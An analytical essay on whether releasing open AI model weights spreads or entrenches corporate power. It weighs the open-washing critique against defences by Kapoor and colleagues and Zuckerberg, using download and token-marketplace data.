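# Do open-weight AI models spread power or entrench it? Replies to the open-washing critique

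## What the open-washing critique says

An open-weight AI model has weights that the public can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on a machine they choose. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on servers that their developers or partners control, and everyone else uses them as a service. Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral have all released weights and called the models "open source".

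Defenders of open-weight releases say they spread power that would otherwise stay with the few companies able to build large models. Critics answer that those companies keep their power, and that calling their models "open" helps them do so. Critics use the term "open-washing" for presenting a model as open or open source while withholding what those words imply. The term covers two separate charges. The first is that the label is misleading, which a company could answer by disclosing more. The second is that the company keeps its power, and critics make this charge even when the company withholds nothing about the model.

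### What a released model contains

A release can include the weights, the code, the training data and a licence, and each lets an outsider do something different.

The weights let an outsider run the model, which is called inference and takes computing power every time. They also let an outsider fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that approves open-source software licences, says users benefit because they can run the model locally and pay only for hardware and electricity, hire any third party to host it, or fine-tune it while keeping control of the data.

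Training code shows how the developer filtered the data and ran the training, so others can repeat or alter the process. The training data lets them investigate why a model answers as it does. OSI's example is Olmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers with access to its full dataset and to versions saved at different points in training added new information to the data and watched the model memorise and forget it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

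The licence sets out what the recipient may legally do with the rest. Terms can differ even within one product line. According to RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026), Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache, a standard open-source licence, and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under terms that restrict commercial use. Meta's Llama licences have also carried restrictions.

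### Open weights and open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has had a formal definition of open-source AI since October 2024. The definition reserves the term for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose without asking permission. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

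Developers can sometimes meet OSI's requirement for data information without sharing the data itself. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, OSI sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they can legally reshare. For data that is public, or that third parties supply (sometimes for a fee), they must say where to get it. For data that they cannot share, such as medical records, they must give enough detail for others to assemble an equivalent set, as a hospital could from its own patients. OSI argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. *MusGO* (2025), a study of openness in music-generating models, reports that some people find the definition so strict that it excludes useful models, while some advocates of open data call the exception for unshared data itself a form of open-washing.

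Few prominent models come close to meeting the standard. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the data information the definition requires. But compliance is possible. The report also describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. When volunteers tested the definition in 2024, models from the Allen Institute, EleutherAI, LLM360 and Google passed, but Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok, from Elon Musk's X, did not.

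OSI's 2026 position is that open-weight models are clearly better than closed ones but give users only some of the four freedoms. OSI adds in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that when a developer withholds data and code, its decisions "become the defaults downstream" for everyone who builds on the model. The G7 countries' digital ministers approved a shared set of terms in May 2026 but conceded that the meaning of both "open-weight" and "open source" AI "remains contested".

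### The 2023 argument about power

*Open (For Business)*, published in August 2023, is the best-known statement of the charge about power. It was written by David Gray Widder, an academic researcher; Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power; and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. They restated the paper in November 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. Widder, West and Whittaker grant that the most open systems offer transparency (outsiders can inspect code, documentation and data), reusability (they may legally reuse them) and extensibility (they can tune an existing model for a new purpose). But they argue that even these systems do not, on their own, ensure "democratic access to or meaningful competition in ...".

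The critics start with what a large model requires: chips, data centres, huge amounts of data, and the labour of engineers and of the people who label and rate examples. Few organisations outside the largest companies can pay for all of it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how the advantage compounds, as access to computing power leads to better models, which attract customers, whose revenue pays for more data centres.

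Releasing weights does not interrupt that cycle, because owning a copy of a finished model does not give anyone the means to make the next one. Serving a large model to millions of people also takes data centres, which the downloader will usually have to rent. Whittaker (2026) argues in *Open Source* that a release also cannot change who has the distribution networks, economies of scale and ability to set tools and standards. Whittaker accuses promoters of "narrative arbitrage", meaning that they apply the reputation open-source software earned by spreading power to something that works differently.

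This is the strongest part of the critique, but it concerns making models more than using them. The developer has already paid for training, so someone whose needs are met by a downloaded model does not have to pay for it again. Whittaker accepts that it is useful to reuse a model, or to run it on one's own premises so that confidential data stays there.

Once a company has released a model or a programming tool, outside developers fix it, extend it and build products around it. Widder and colleagues say this gives companies free labour and makes their way of doing things the standard. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) give the example of PyTorch, a framework for building models that originated at Meta. They argue that control of such a platform lets its owner shape the default designs, working methods and benchmarks of a whole field.

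In an interview that the AI Now Institute republished as *The Deceptive Fantasy Behind Llama 2 and Other Open Source AI*, West cites IBM and Google as precedents. IBM put a billion dollars into the open-source operating system Linux because it feared Microsoft's dominance, and Google opened Android hoping to compete with Apple's iPhone. Both companies were challenging a stronger rival, so their examples are better evidence that companies open technology out of self-interest than that doing so entrenches their power.

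The labour claim can be tested more directly on llama.cpp, free software that runs language models on ordinary computers. The programmer Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023, when Meta's own code for running its LLaMA model was written for expensive Nvidia hardware. An outsider thus made Meta's weights far more widely usable, at no charge to Meta. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) classifies 7,681 accepted code contributions to the project by author and purpose. Individuals made roughly 65% of contributions in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026, as the share from company employees and the core team grew. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models.

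Lee and colleagues read this as capture moving from the model to the software and hardware needed to run it. Their evidence fits the 2023 mechanism only in part. Chip vendors, Hugging Face and the core maintainers gained control, while the companies that own the models share the work of making them run. Volunteers also supply a shrinking share of the labour. Support for Nvidia's chips attracted about 800 contributions, nearly twice as many as support for Apple's, but the software now runs on 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from makers with almost no presence in cloud data centres.

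Finally, Widder and colleagues argue that large companies use the language of openness to strengthen their position as governments consider new rules. The companies do this by presenting light regulation of "open" AI as a defence of innovation and democracy. Widder and colleagues are equally suspicious of the opposing lobby, which says that open models are too dangerous. They ask why a powerful model should be any safer when people reach it through a Microsoft or Google cloud contract. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who once led IBM's Linux initiative, quotes the relevant passages in a summary of the paper.

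### The charge of mislabelling

The European Union's AI Act gave companies a reason to call their models open. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, quote a February 2024 text of the law that exempted models under a free and open licence from detailed technical documentation and required a summary of the training content instead. They feared that a company could qualify for the exemption by releasing only its model's weights, the least intelligible part of the system, under an approved licence.

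They audited 40 text generators and 6 image generators that described themselves as open, judging each on 14 dimensions that covered the availability of components, the quality of documentation, and access and licensing. Each dimension scored 1 if open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed, and they linked every judgement to public evidence. Their worked example compares Llama 2 with BloomZ, a model from an international research collaboration.

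| | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code for training, fine-tuning and running | Scripts for running only |
| Data for the base model | Documented in detail | A vague reference to public sources |
| Data for fine-tuning | A named, documented collection | Undisclosed |
| Weights | Freely available | Available after a consent form |
| Peer-reviewed papers | Several | None known |

Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered little besides weights, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT, which the researchers included as a closed reference point. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all ranked low. BloomZ, the Allen Institute's OLMo and LLM360's AmberChat ranked highest. Among image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out for its openness. Auditors with access to image datasets like those used to train Stable Diffusion had already found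 pornography and harmful stereotypes in them, and withholding data prevents this kind of scrutiny.

The result has broadly held up. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of 30, against 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs, though all five release their flagship models openly. Rankings still depend on what the auditor counts. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weighted all 14 dimensions equally and acknowledged that other weightings were possible. Their project's successor, the European Open Source AI Index, ranked IBM's Granite slightly below Alibaba's Qwen in July 2025.

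Evidence is mixed on whether the label deceives anyone. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite headlines in *Wired* and *Fortune* that repeated Meta's "open source" claim. But *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, found that members were well aware of the missing data and licence limits and argued about them in detail. Smith and colleagues report that neither the EU nor OSI recognises Llama 2 as open source, despite Meta's label.

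### Four things "power" can mean

Much of the dispute comes from using "power" to mean several things. Smith and colleagues distinguish power over definitions, over infrastructure, and over the values built into a model. Separating four kinds of power helps in judging who gains from a release, because a release can spread one kind and leave another as concentrated as before.

*Deciding how a model behaves.* Open weights do the most to spread this kind of power. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse recall that many research teams relied on OpenAI's davinci models until the company retired them, which made the teams' work hard to reproduce. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and its holder can fine-tune it. Signal uses a small open-source model to find and blur faces in photographs without any picture leaving the user's phone. But the developer's choices persist as defaults.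 Smith and colleagues mention users who found that DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square.

A free model can take users from a dominant company, but it can also make its own developer dominant. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse noticed small companies giving up their own models to build on Meta's or Mistral's. These companies could now adapt a capable model as they liked, but fewer organisations were making models.

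The 2023 critique is mainly about the power that comes from controlling upstream resources such as chips, and full disclosure of code and data would not change who holds that power. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own servers gains control over the model and its patients' data, but it has also had to buy chips, very possibly from the same supplier as everyone else.

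A company can give its weights away and still have more influence than its users over policy, including what the law counts as open and which models are exempt from a rule. Its lobbyists may cite those users as the reason for an exemption. Open Future, a European group that works on digital commons, responded to the 2023 paper with *AI and the Commons* (2024). *AI and the Commons* accepts the critics' diagnosis but rejects the inference that openness is worthless. It argues that openness can both challenge and enable concentrated power, and that public investment in computing and shared datasets would help determine which it does.

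## The arguments that open weights spread power, and the critics' answers

Widder and colleagues posted their critique in August 2023, and the two best-known defences of open weights followed in 2024. In February, researchers led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford set out what releasing weights changes. In July, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the company's releases in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. The critics' article in *Nature* came out that November, but its argument predates the letter. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, an electrical engineer and two law professors, answered Zuckerberg by name in *Open-Access AI* (2024).

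### From downloadable weights to spread power

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls a foundation model (a large general-purpose model used to build many applications) open if its weights are widely available. The developer need not release code or data, and may restrict who uses the model and for what. Llama 2 is therefore open by this definition, though not by the OSI's. The charge of mislabelling has little bearing on the paper's argument, which is about what people can do with weights.

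Most of the 25 authors work at universities and non-profits, but some work at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which have an interest in open releases. Another author, Stefano Maffulli, headed the OSI and was no ally of Meta. He accused Zuckerberg of "really bullying the industry to follow his lead" on the meaning of open source, a remark quoted from *The Economist* in The Decoder's *Meta accused of open washing AI models clashing with open source purists*.

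The group lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

- Broader access: nearly anyone can get the weights. Limits on who may have them are hard to enforce, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023.
- Greater customizability: users can fine-tune the model, remove parts of it, or store its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Closed developers allow some changes, on their own terms.
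- Local use: people can adapt and run the model on their own hardware without sending data to its developer.
- No recall: the developer can stop new downloads but cannot revoke existing copies.
- Weak monitoring: the developer does not normally see what people do with the model.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that wider access and customizability let more people decide what a model may do. The developer of a closed model sets the limits for everyone. They compare this power to that of social media platforms, since people increasingly get information and communicate through AI models. The developer of an open-weight model still sets its starting behaviour, but others can change it. For example, one research team used models without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including abusively, because most closed models would have suppressed the output.

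*When Openness Fails* (2025) separates three things that this argument joins: the properties of a release, the actions it allows, and the effects people hope for. A licence may let anyone modify a model even though most people lack the computing power to fine-tune it. How much this matters depends on the model. Lee and colleagues explain that llama.cpp can store weights with reduced precision, for example in four bits each, which lets a model with 7 billion parameters fit in an ordinary computer's memory. Retraining a very large model takes far more computing power than running a small one.

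Smith and colleagues object that a model's creators still choose the values built into it. That is true, but customers of a closed model also inherit its developer's choices and have fewer ways to change them.

The "more people" Kapoor and colleagues refer to are the downstream developers who build on a model. A customer using a shop's chatbot has no more say over it if the shop built it on Llama than if the shop rented a closed model. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that open-source software had the same limited result. The free-software movement set out to free computer users but freed developers instead. Kelkar does not see this as a betrayal, because sharing code was a means to several ends, which changed as the world did. The people who now agree on releasing weights also want different things, and Kelkar thinks they must decide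 whom they want to free.

Kelkar's distinction is weaker where users can do a developer's work themselves. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein, who trains activists for the Human Rights Foundation, describes activists who used AI agents to make apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests more securely. They only had to tell the agent what they wanted. But Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run such agents.

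### Competition, and what the defenders concede

The second benefit Kapoor and colleagues attribute to access and customizability is competition among products built on models. Few organisations can afford to train a foundation model. Their example is the Llama 2 series, which took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. At the cloud rental price of about $1.80 an hour in February 2024, that training would have cost about $6 million. This sum excludes staff, data and failed experiments, and it is no guide to what a leading model costs in 2026. A start-up that downloads the model can enter the market for legal or medical software without first raising that money. Kapoor and colleagues say this limits "vertical cascading", in which concentration among the makers of models spreads to the markets below them.

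Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier brief by some of the same researchers, adds that a small business can choose among several open models, which are often cheaper than closed ones.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect customised models to reduce the risk that many products share one flaw. They compare this risk with Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that threatened a vast number of computers because so many depended on Intel and ARM-based processors. Fine-tuning can make the products built on a model more varied, but it may leave a shared flaw in place. Nobel and colleagues point out that when a flaw comes from a model's architecture or training data, companies that build on the model may have to ask its original developer for a fix, much as they would with a closed model.

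Defenders of open weights concede several limitations. Developers of open models generally do not receive the user feedback and usage logs that help closed developers improve their products. Heavy customization also splits usage among many versions, which reduces economies of scale. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that merging separately tuned models might recover some of the loss, but in 2024 that was still a research direction. They accept that weights do not reveal where the data came from, how workers were treated or how much energy training used. Citing Widder and colleagues, they also say that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among suppliers of computing and specialised chips.

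Some critics accept the defenders' main point in return. A chapter on the AI Now Institute's website cites the 2023 critique while arguing that "meaningful openness" belongs in any public-interest AI because it challenges entrenched power. Both camps therefore agree that upstream concentration will persist and that openness can still be worth having. They disagree about how much the downstream gains are worth while upstream markets stay concentrated.

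*Considerations for governing open foundation models*, which the defenders published in *Science* in 2024, argues that rules can damage the innovation that depends on open models even if they never mention those models. The clearest example in the group's 2023 brief is liability. If a law holds developers liable for whatever people generate with their models or modified versions of them, a company that released its weights must answer for changes made by strangers it can't block, whereas a closed developer can at least block a customer.

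That is a good reason to write such rules carefully, but it also helps large companies. The brief's list of developers that often release models openly includes both Meta and EleutherAI, a non-profit. An exemption based on open release alone would cover both, which is why Widder and colleagues distrust lobbying for such an exemption. Lawmakers could exempt EleutherAI but not Meta by also setting a limit on company size.

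### The Linux analogy

Zuckerberg's letter begins with the history of operating systems. Large technology companies once invested in their own closed versions of Unix. Linux, which anyone could modify, caught up with these versions and replaced many of them. It now runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way and future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry.

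The critics answer that AI, unlike ordinary software, needs "specialized and costly resources", a phrase Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes from Widder and colleagues. Building Linux or Unix did not require a data centre, and two programmers at Bell Labs had Unix working by 1970. According to Kelkar, AT&T, which owned Unix, licensed it to university departments for between $150 and $800, and the departments then modified it themselves.

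Running costs also differ. A software library can run on ordinary processors, but *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that serving large models currently depends on a few hosting companies.

Nobel and colleagues also compare open weights with Linux, which outsiders can improve in two ways. They can submit changes to the main project. Intel and AMD, for instance, maintain the code that makes Linux work on their chips, and every other user benefits. They can also start a "fork", a separate version that develops in its own direction. Apple built the core of its Mac operating system partly on the work of open-source projects because it had their source code. Nobel and colleagues argue that weights alone allow neither. Training compresses the data and loses information, they say, so nobody can reconstruct the data from the finished model. Without the data, they argue, even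 a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3.

They overstate this. An outsider with the weights can train them further on new data to produce a separate version that Meta does not control. But the outsider cannot repeat the original training with different data or a different architecture. Publishing the original data would remove one obstacle to that, but the outsider would still have to pay for the computing. An outsider who could afford the computing might also be able to assemble new data.

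Nobel and colleagues also accept part of the analogy with Linux. A foundation model has little use until someone builds a product around it, and open weights make that work cheaper and free developers from a supplier's restrictions. *Open AI in the Wild* finds that incomplete releases still support downstream innovation, and that people who run models themselves care more about usefulness and independence than about formal definitions. The analogy fits products built on a model fairly well, though it is a poor fit for the model itself.

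### Lock-in, and who makes the next model

Zuckerberg also argues that organisations do not want to depend on a supplier that can change a model, its price or its terms of use. He cites Meta's own experience with Apple, whose rules have limited what Meta can offer on Apple's devices. A company with its own copy of a model can run it where it likes and let hosts compete for its business.

Critics reply that such a company still depends on Meta. Mark Surman, who heads the Mozilla Foundation, wants a strict definition of open-source AI so that developers can use models like Llama without being "at the whim" of Zuckerberg's goodwill, in the words of The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community*. Nobel and colleagues argue that as long as Meta withholds its training data, it alone decides what the next Llama will be and on what terms people may use it. They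 expect this to suit Meta, because a handful of giants would make the models while many client companies took the risk of finding profitable uses for them.

Their precedent is Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Brave and Microsoft's Edge are now largely repackaged versions of Chromium, and Google has an outsized influence on how the web develops. But Chromium's code is open and anyone may fork it, so missing components cannot explain Google's influence. The cost of maintaining a browser is a more likely explanation. The example therefore fits the 2023 critique, that full disclosure would leave power where it was, better than it fits the complaint about Meta's data.

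Users of open weights, unlike a closed model's customers, can nevertheless keep the old version if they dislike the next one. Both groups can switch to another developer's model if a good one exists. Meta's control over Llama's successors matters less as long as Alibaba, Mistral or DeepSeek keeps releasing comparable models.

### A company that does not sell models

Zuckerberg then writes in the letter that Meta can afford to give models away because selling access to them is not its business. Releasing Llama, he argues, does not undercut Meta's revenue the way a closed developer would undercut its own by releasing a model. Readers could take this as a reason to trust that the releases would continue.

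The critics see the same fact as a commercial strategy. When one layer of an industry becomes free, customers have more to spend on the layers around it, and companies that own those layers gain. Economists call this commoditising a complement. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies often join open-source software projects to cut development costs, expand their market, or make a neighbouring layer cheap while they keep an advantage elsewhere. Meta sells advertising on platforms with billions of users, and cheap models could improve those platforms while depriving OpenAI and Google of income. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), an AFP report on the letter, says doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model.

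Nvidia is a more recent example. Gladstein praises its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for promoting a 2026 letter in favour of open weights. More than 150 companies signed the letter, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, whoever made the models, so it profits when models are free and plentiful.

A release can be useful to the people who download it even if the company's motive is selfish, but the motive affects how long they can expect releases to continue. Zuckerberg reasons that Meta can release models because it does not sell access to them. That reason would disappear if Meta began to sell access, or judged that a model gave it an advantage worth protecting.

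### Equal access and bad actors

Zuckerberg's fourth argument is about safety. He argues that criminals and hostile states will get hold of AI, but that if everyone has access to models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

This argument is in tension with the claim that open weights spread power, because it works only if computing power stays unequal and trustworthy actors hold most of it. Widder and colleagues regard that same inequality as the problem.

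The argument also depends on the type of harm. Kapoor and colleagues assessed how much risk open models add to what existed before for two kinds of misuse. In February 2024, they judged the added risk from tools that search software for security flaws to be low. Defenders could use the same tools, and Google was already using language models in its malware-detection service. But they assumed that defenders would keep investing in their tools and that these would remain better than attackers' tools. More capable models could change that balance.

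They found a considerable added risk in their other case, sexual images of real people made without consent. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, and users can easily remove the safeguards from an open model. Once someone has made an image, an institution's larger computers do little to help the victim. It helps somewhat when websites remove the images and hosts stop distributing models designed to make them.

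Equal access also depends on future releases. Smith and colleagues point out that developers control what they open, when, and on what conditions. People who have today's open model will fall behind if its developer keeps the next one closed, and they cannot force the developer to release it.

### Weights cannot be recalled

Defenders of open weights reply that no later decision can undo a release. A developer can take down the official download, and websites that host models can remove their copies, but people who already have the weights can keep using them and share them over peer-to-peer networks. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from all customers at once. Kapoor and colleagues say such withdrawals are routine and have undermined scientific work.

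*Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* supports the argument by noting that others can retrieve published weights years later, but adds that an exact rerun may also depend on the original settings, software and hardware.

Gladstein makes a political argument for open models. A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude leaves a record on a company's servers, where governments can request it and spies can steal it. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments do not have. By contrast, Gladstein writes, "no one can stop you from downloading a local model".

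That claim is too strong for new downloads. Gladstein gives Hugging Face as an example of a place to find models, and according to the same article, Nvidia now owns it. A government or an owner could pressure a central website, though existing copies of the models would survive.

The protection is also stronger for some users than others. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers have trouble enforcing limits on how people use released weights. An anonymous activist can ignore a licence, but a bank has to consider its lawyers and regulators, so restrictive terms may bind it even though nobody can delete its copy. An old model also stays only as capable as it was at release while newer ones improve, so its owner remains independent but falls behind.

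### Questions that need data

People who have a released model can alter and keep their copy, which people who rent a model can't. Having the copy doesn't give them control over chips or the next model. We can establish both points by reasoning alone, but neither is enough to determine how much power open weights shift.

If the defenders are right about competition, many companies should be building AI products on open models and earning money from them. If the critics are right about commoditised models, the money should go mainly to cloud providers, chip makers and owners of large platforms. The argument about lock-in depends on whether users move between Llama, Qwen and other models, and on how many developers are still making open ones. Download counts cannot settle Kelkar's objection, because they do not show whether people using the finished product can change anything about it.

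## Who makes, uses and earns from open models

Hugging Face logs every download from its site, so its records are the longest-running evidence on whose open models people choose. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses them to trace 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the study used internal logs not shown on the public site.

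Raw download counts measure use poorly, because some software downloads the same old model every time it runs a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. For most comparisons, they also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. When they tracked developers' shares over time, they credited downloads of an adapted model to the original model's developer.

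### Concentration among developers

They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly. Suppose three companies have 20% of downloads each and 40 small developers have 1% each. The index is 3 × 0.2² + 40 × 0.01², or 0.124. If one of the three bought the other two, the big companies' combined share would still be 60%, but the index would rise to 0.6² + 40 × 0.01², or 0.364.

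Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads, and the United States had more than 60%. Longpre and colleagues give 2021 index values of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. These values seem to be swapped, because a country with more than 60% of downloads would by itself add more than 0.36 to the country index.

Concentration then fell steeply. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, thousands of people published their own variants of it, often to produce a particular artistic style. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%. Among the most popular models, companies' share fell from 69% in 2022 and earlier to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%.

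This supports the defenders' claim that open weights let more people take part, but most activity involves small models. The median downloaded model had 326 million parameters in 2023 and 406 million in 2025. Over the same period the mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion, because a minority of users with powerful hardware moved to very large models. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many organisations could train a leading model, which is the critics' main concern.

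New intermediaries have also appeared. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding, from llama.cpp, that control concentrated around the software needed to run models.

### The rise of Chinese models

Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%, which put China ahead for the first time. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had 14%, and the concentration indices began to rise again. Longpre and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may be starting a new consolidation of the market.

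Consolidation was still slight in that data. Squaring and adding the shares the researchers list for individual developers gives a concentration index of roughly 0.05, although this understates the original developers' share because it credits repackaged copies to the repackager. The national comparison is also incomplete. More than half of the downloads are not assigned to either side, because the researchers did not identify individual users' countries, to protect privacy, and online groups have no country.

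The same records support the charge of mislabelling. Models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and earlier to 39.8% in 2025. These percentages come from a hand-annotated sample of the most popular models. Some of the fall may reflect a shift in downloads from small models that classify text or images to large ones that generate them. Longpre and colleagues call a model with disclosed data "truly open source", but the OSI's definition is stricter because it also requires code.

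Download counts miss much of how models are used. A hosting company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts the same as a hobbyist who tries it once and deletes it. The counts also exclude closed models and revenue. Longpre and colleagues describe downloads as "at best proxies for real usage" and advise using them for broad trends.

### Tokens and revenue

Online marketplaces show how much models are used, which download logs don't. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers access to hundreds of open and closed models through one interface and records how many tokens each model processes. Frank Nagle of MIT, who is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech tracked its daily traffic from May to September 2025. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that closed models processed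 almost 80% of the tokens and earned almost 96% of the revenue.

Those shares imply that closed models earned about six times as much per token as open models. Closed models accounted for 96% of revenue and 80% of tokens, and open models for 4% and 20%. Nagle and Yue found average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, which imply a multiple closer to eight.

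Customers paid this premium even though open models scored about 90% as well on benchmarks and usually caught up within 13 weeks. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching to open models wherever they were cheaper and better would save customers worldwide about $25 billion a year. They applied the savings available on OpenRouter to a $35 billion market and left out the cost of switching, which Nagle accepts can be considerable.

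Use of open models has since grown very quickly. Chinese open models had 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 and averaged 13% in 2025, with a peak near 30%, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025). Despite that headline, the figures cover only OpenRouter, a single marketplace. Mozilla found that by August 2026 eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models had open weights, seven of them built by Chinese developers. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models generated 69.1% of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed.

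Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and publishes its shares of both tokens and spending. The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the July figures from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The last column below is calculated in the same way as for 2025.

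| Period | Marketplace | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of money | Money per token: all other models relative to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–Sept 2025 | OpenRouter | about 20% | about 4% | 6 times |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | just under 4% | 10 times |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% | 8 times |

The open-weight share of tokens has since passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), published in mid-October. Closed models still had about 86% of spending in August, the latest month with figures for both. A falling share need not mean falling income, because total spending is growing so fast. It rose 37% in July, so spending on everything except the open-weight labs grew by about 30% in the month those labs doubled their share.

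Anthropic received 65% of July's spending with 30% of the tokens, and more than 80% of spending on coding agents. Vercel's explanation is that customers send high-volume tasks to cheap models and pay more where mistakes would be serious. But open models have begun to compete for the higher-priced work. Two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open models' share of spending in July, at over eleven times DeepSeek's price per token.

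Vercel counts as open only four Chinese labs that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so its figures for open models leave out Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. It also values every request at the developer's list price, whatever the customer paid. DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August, according to Mozilla, which may explain some of that month's jump in spending.

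Mozilla announced in July 2026 that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative, citing the same Mozilla report, gives 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, the same shares Nagle and Yue found for 2025. Mozilla therefore very probably combined the 2025 revenue share with a newer estimate of use. The 4% figure was still about right for Vercel's customers in June 2026 but far too low two months later.

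### Who benefits from cheap tokens

The revenue figures support the critics' point that giving weights away has not yet spread the income from AI very far. Most customer spending still goes to a few companies with closed models. The figures do not confirm the critics' claim that models become commodities while cloud providers and chip makers collect the gains, because marketplaces record spending by model and not what the model's developer or host then pays for computing.

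The figures also don't refute the defenders' claim about downstream competition, because neither OpenRouter nor Vercel records what companies that build on the models earn from their own customers. A start-up that builds legal software, for example, gains an advantage by paying a sixth as much for tokens.

The evidence on lock-in largely supports the defenders. Google's models handled nearly 40% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April 2026 and 11% in July, while DeepSeek's share rose from under 1% to about a quarter. Of the teams that used the gateway heavily in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. But the gateway makes switching a one-line change for closed models too, so open weights are only part of the reason switching is easy. Open weights add the competition between hosts that Zuckerberg described, which helps customers when a developer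 raises its price, as DeepSeek did.

DeepSeek's growth also makes the possible new concentration look more serious than it did in the download data. In June, DeepSeek accounted for 22.6 of the 29 percentage points that Vercel assigned to open models, or 78%. By July, its share of the open-model total had fallen to roughly 70% as Moonshot and Z.ai grew. These percentages overstate DeepSeek's share of all open models because Vercel leaves so many out, but they show how heavily the gain in volume depended on one company. People worried about American technology companies could welcome this, but it would still concern those worried about concentration in general.

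### Why marketplaces are not the whole market

OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on inference. In late 2025 it was processing more than 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's service for developers alone averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October, according to a16z's *State of AI*. Neither token count includes use through ChatGPT subscriptions.

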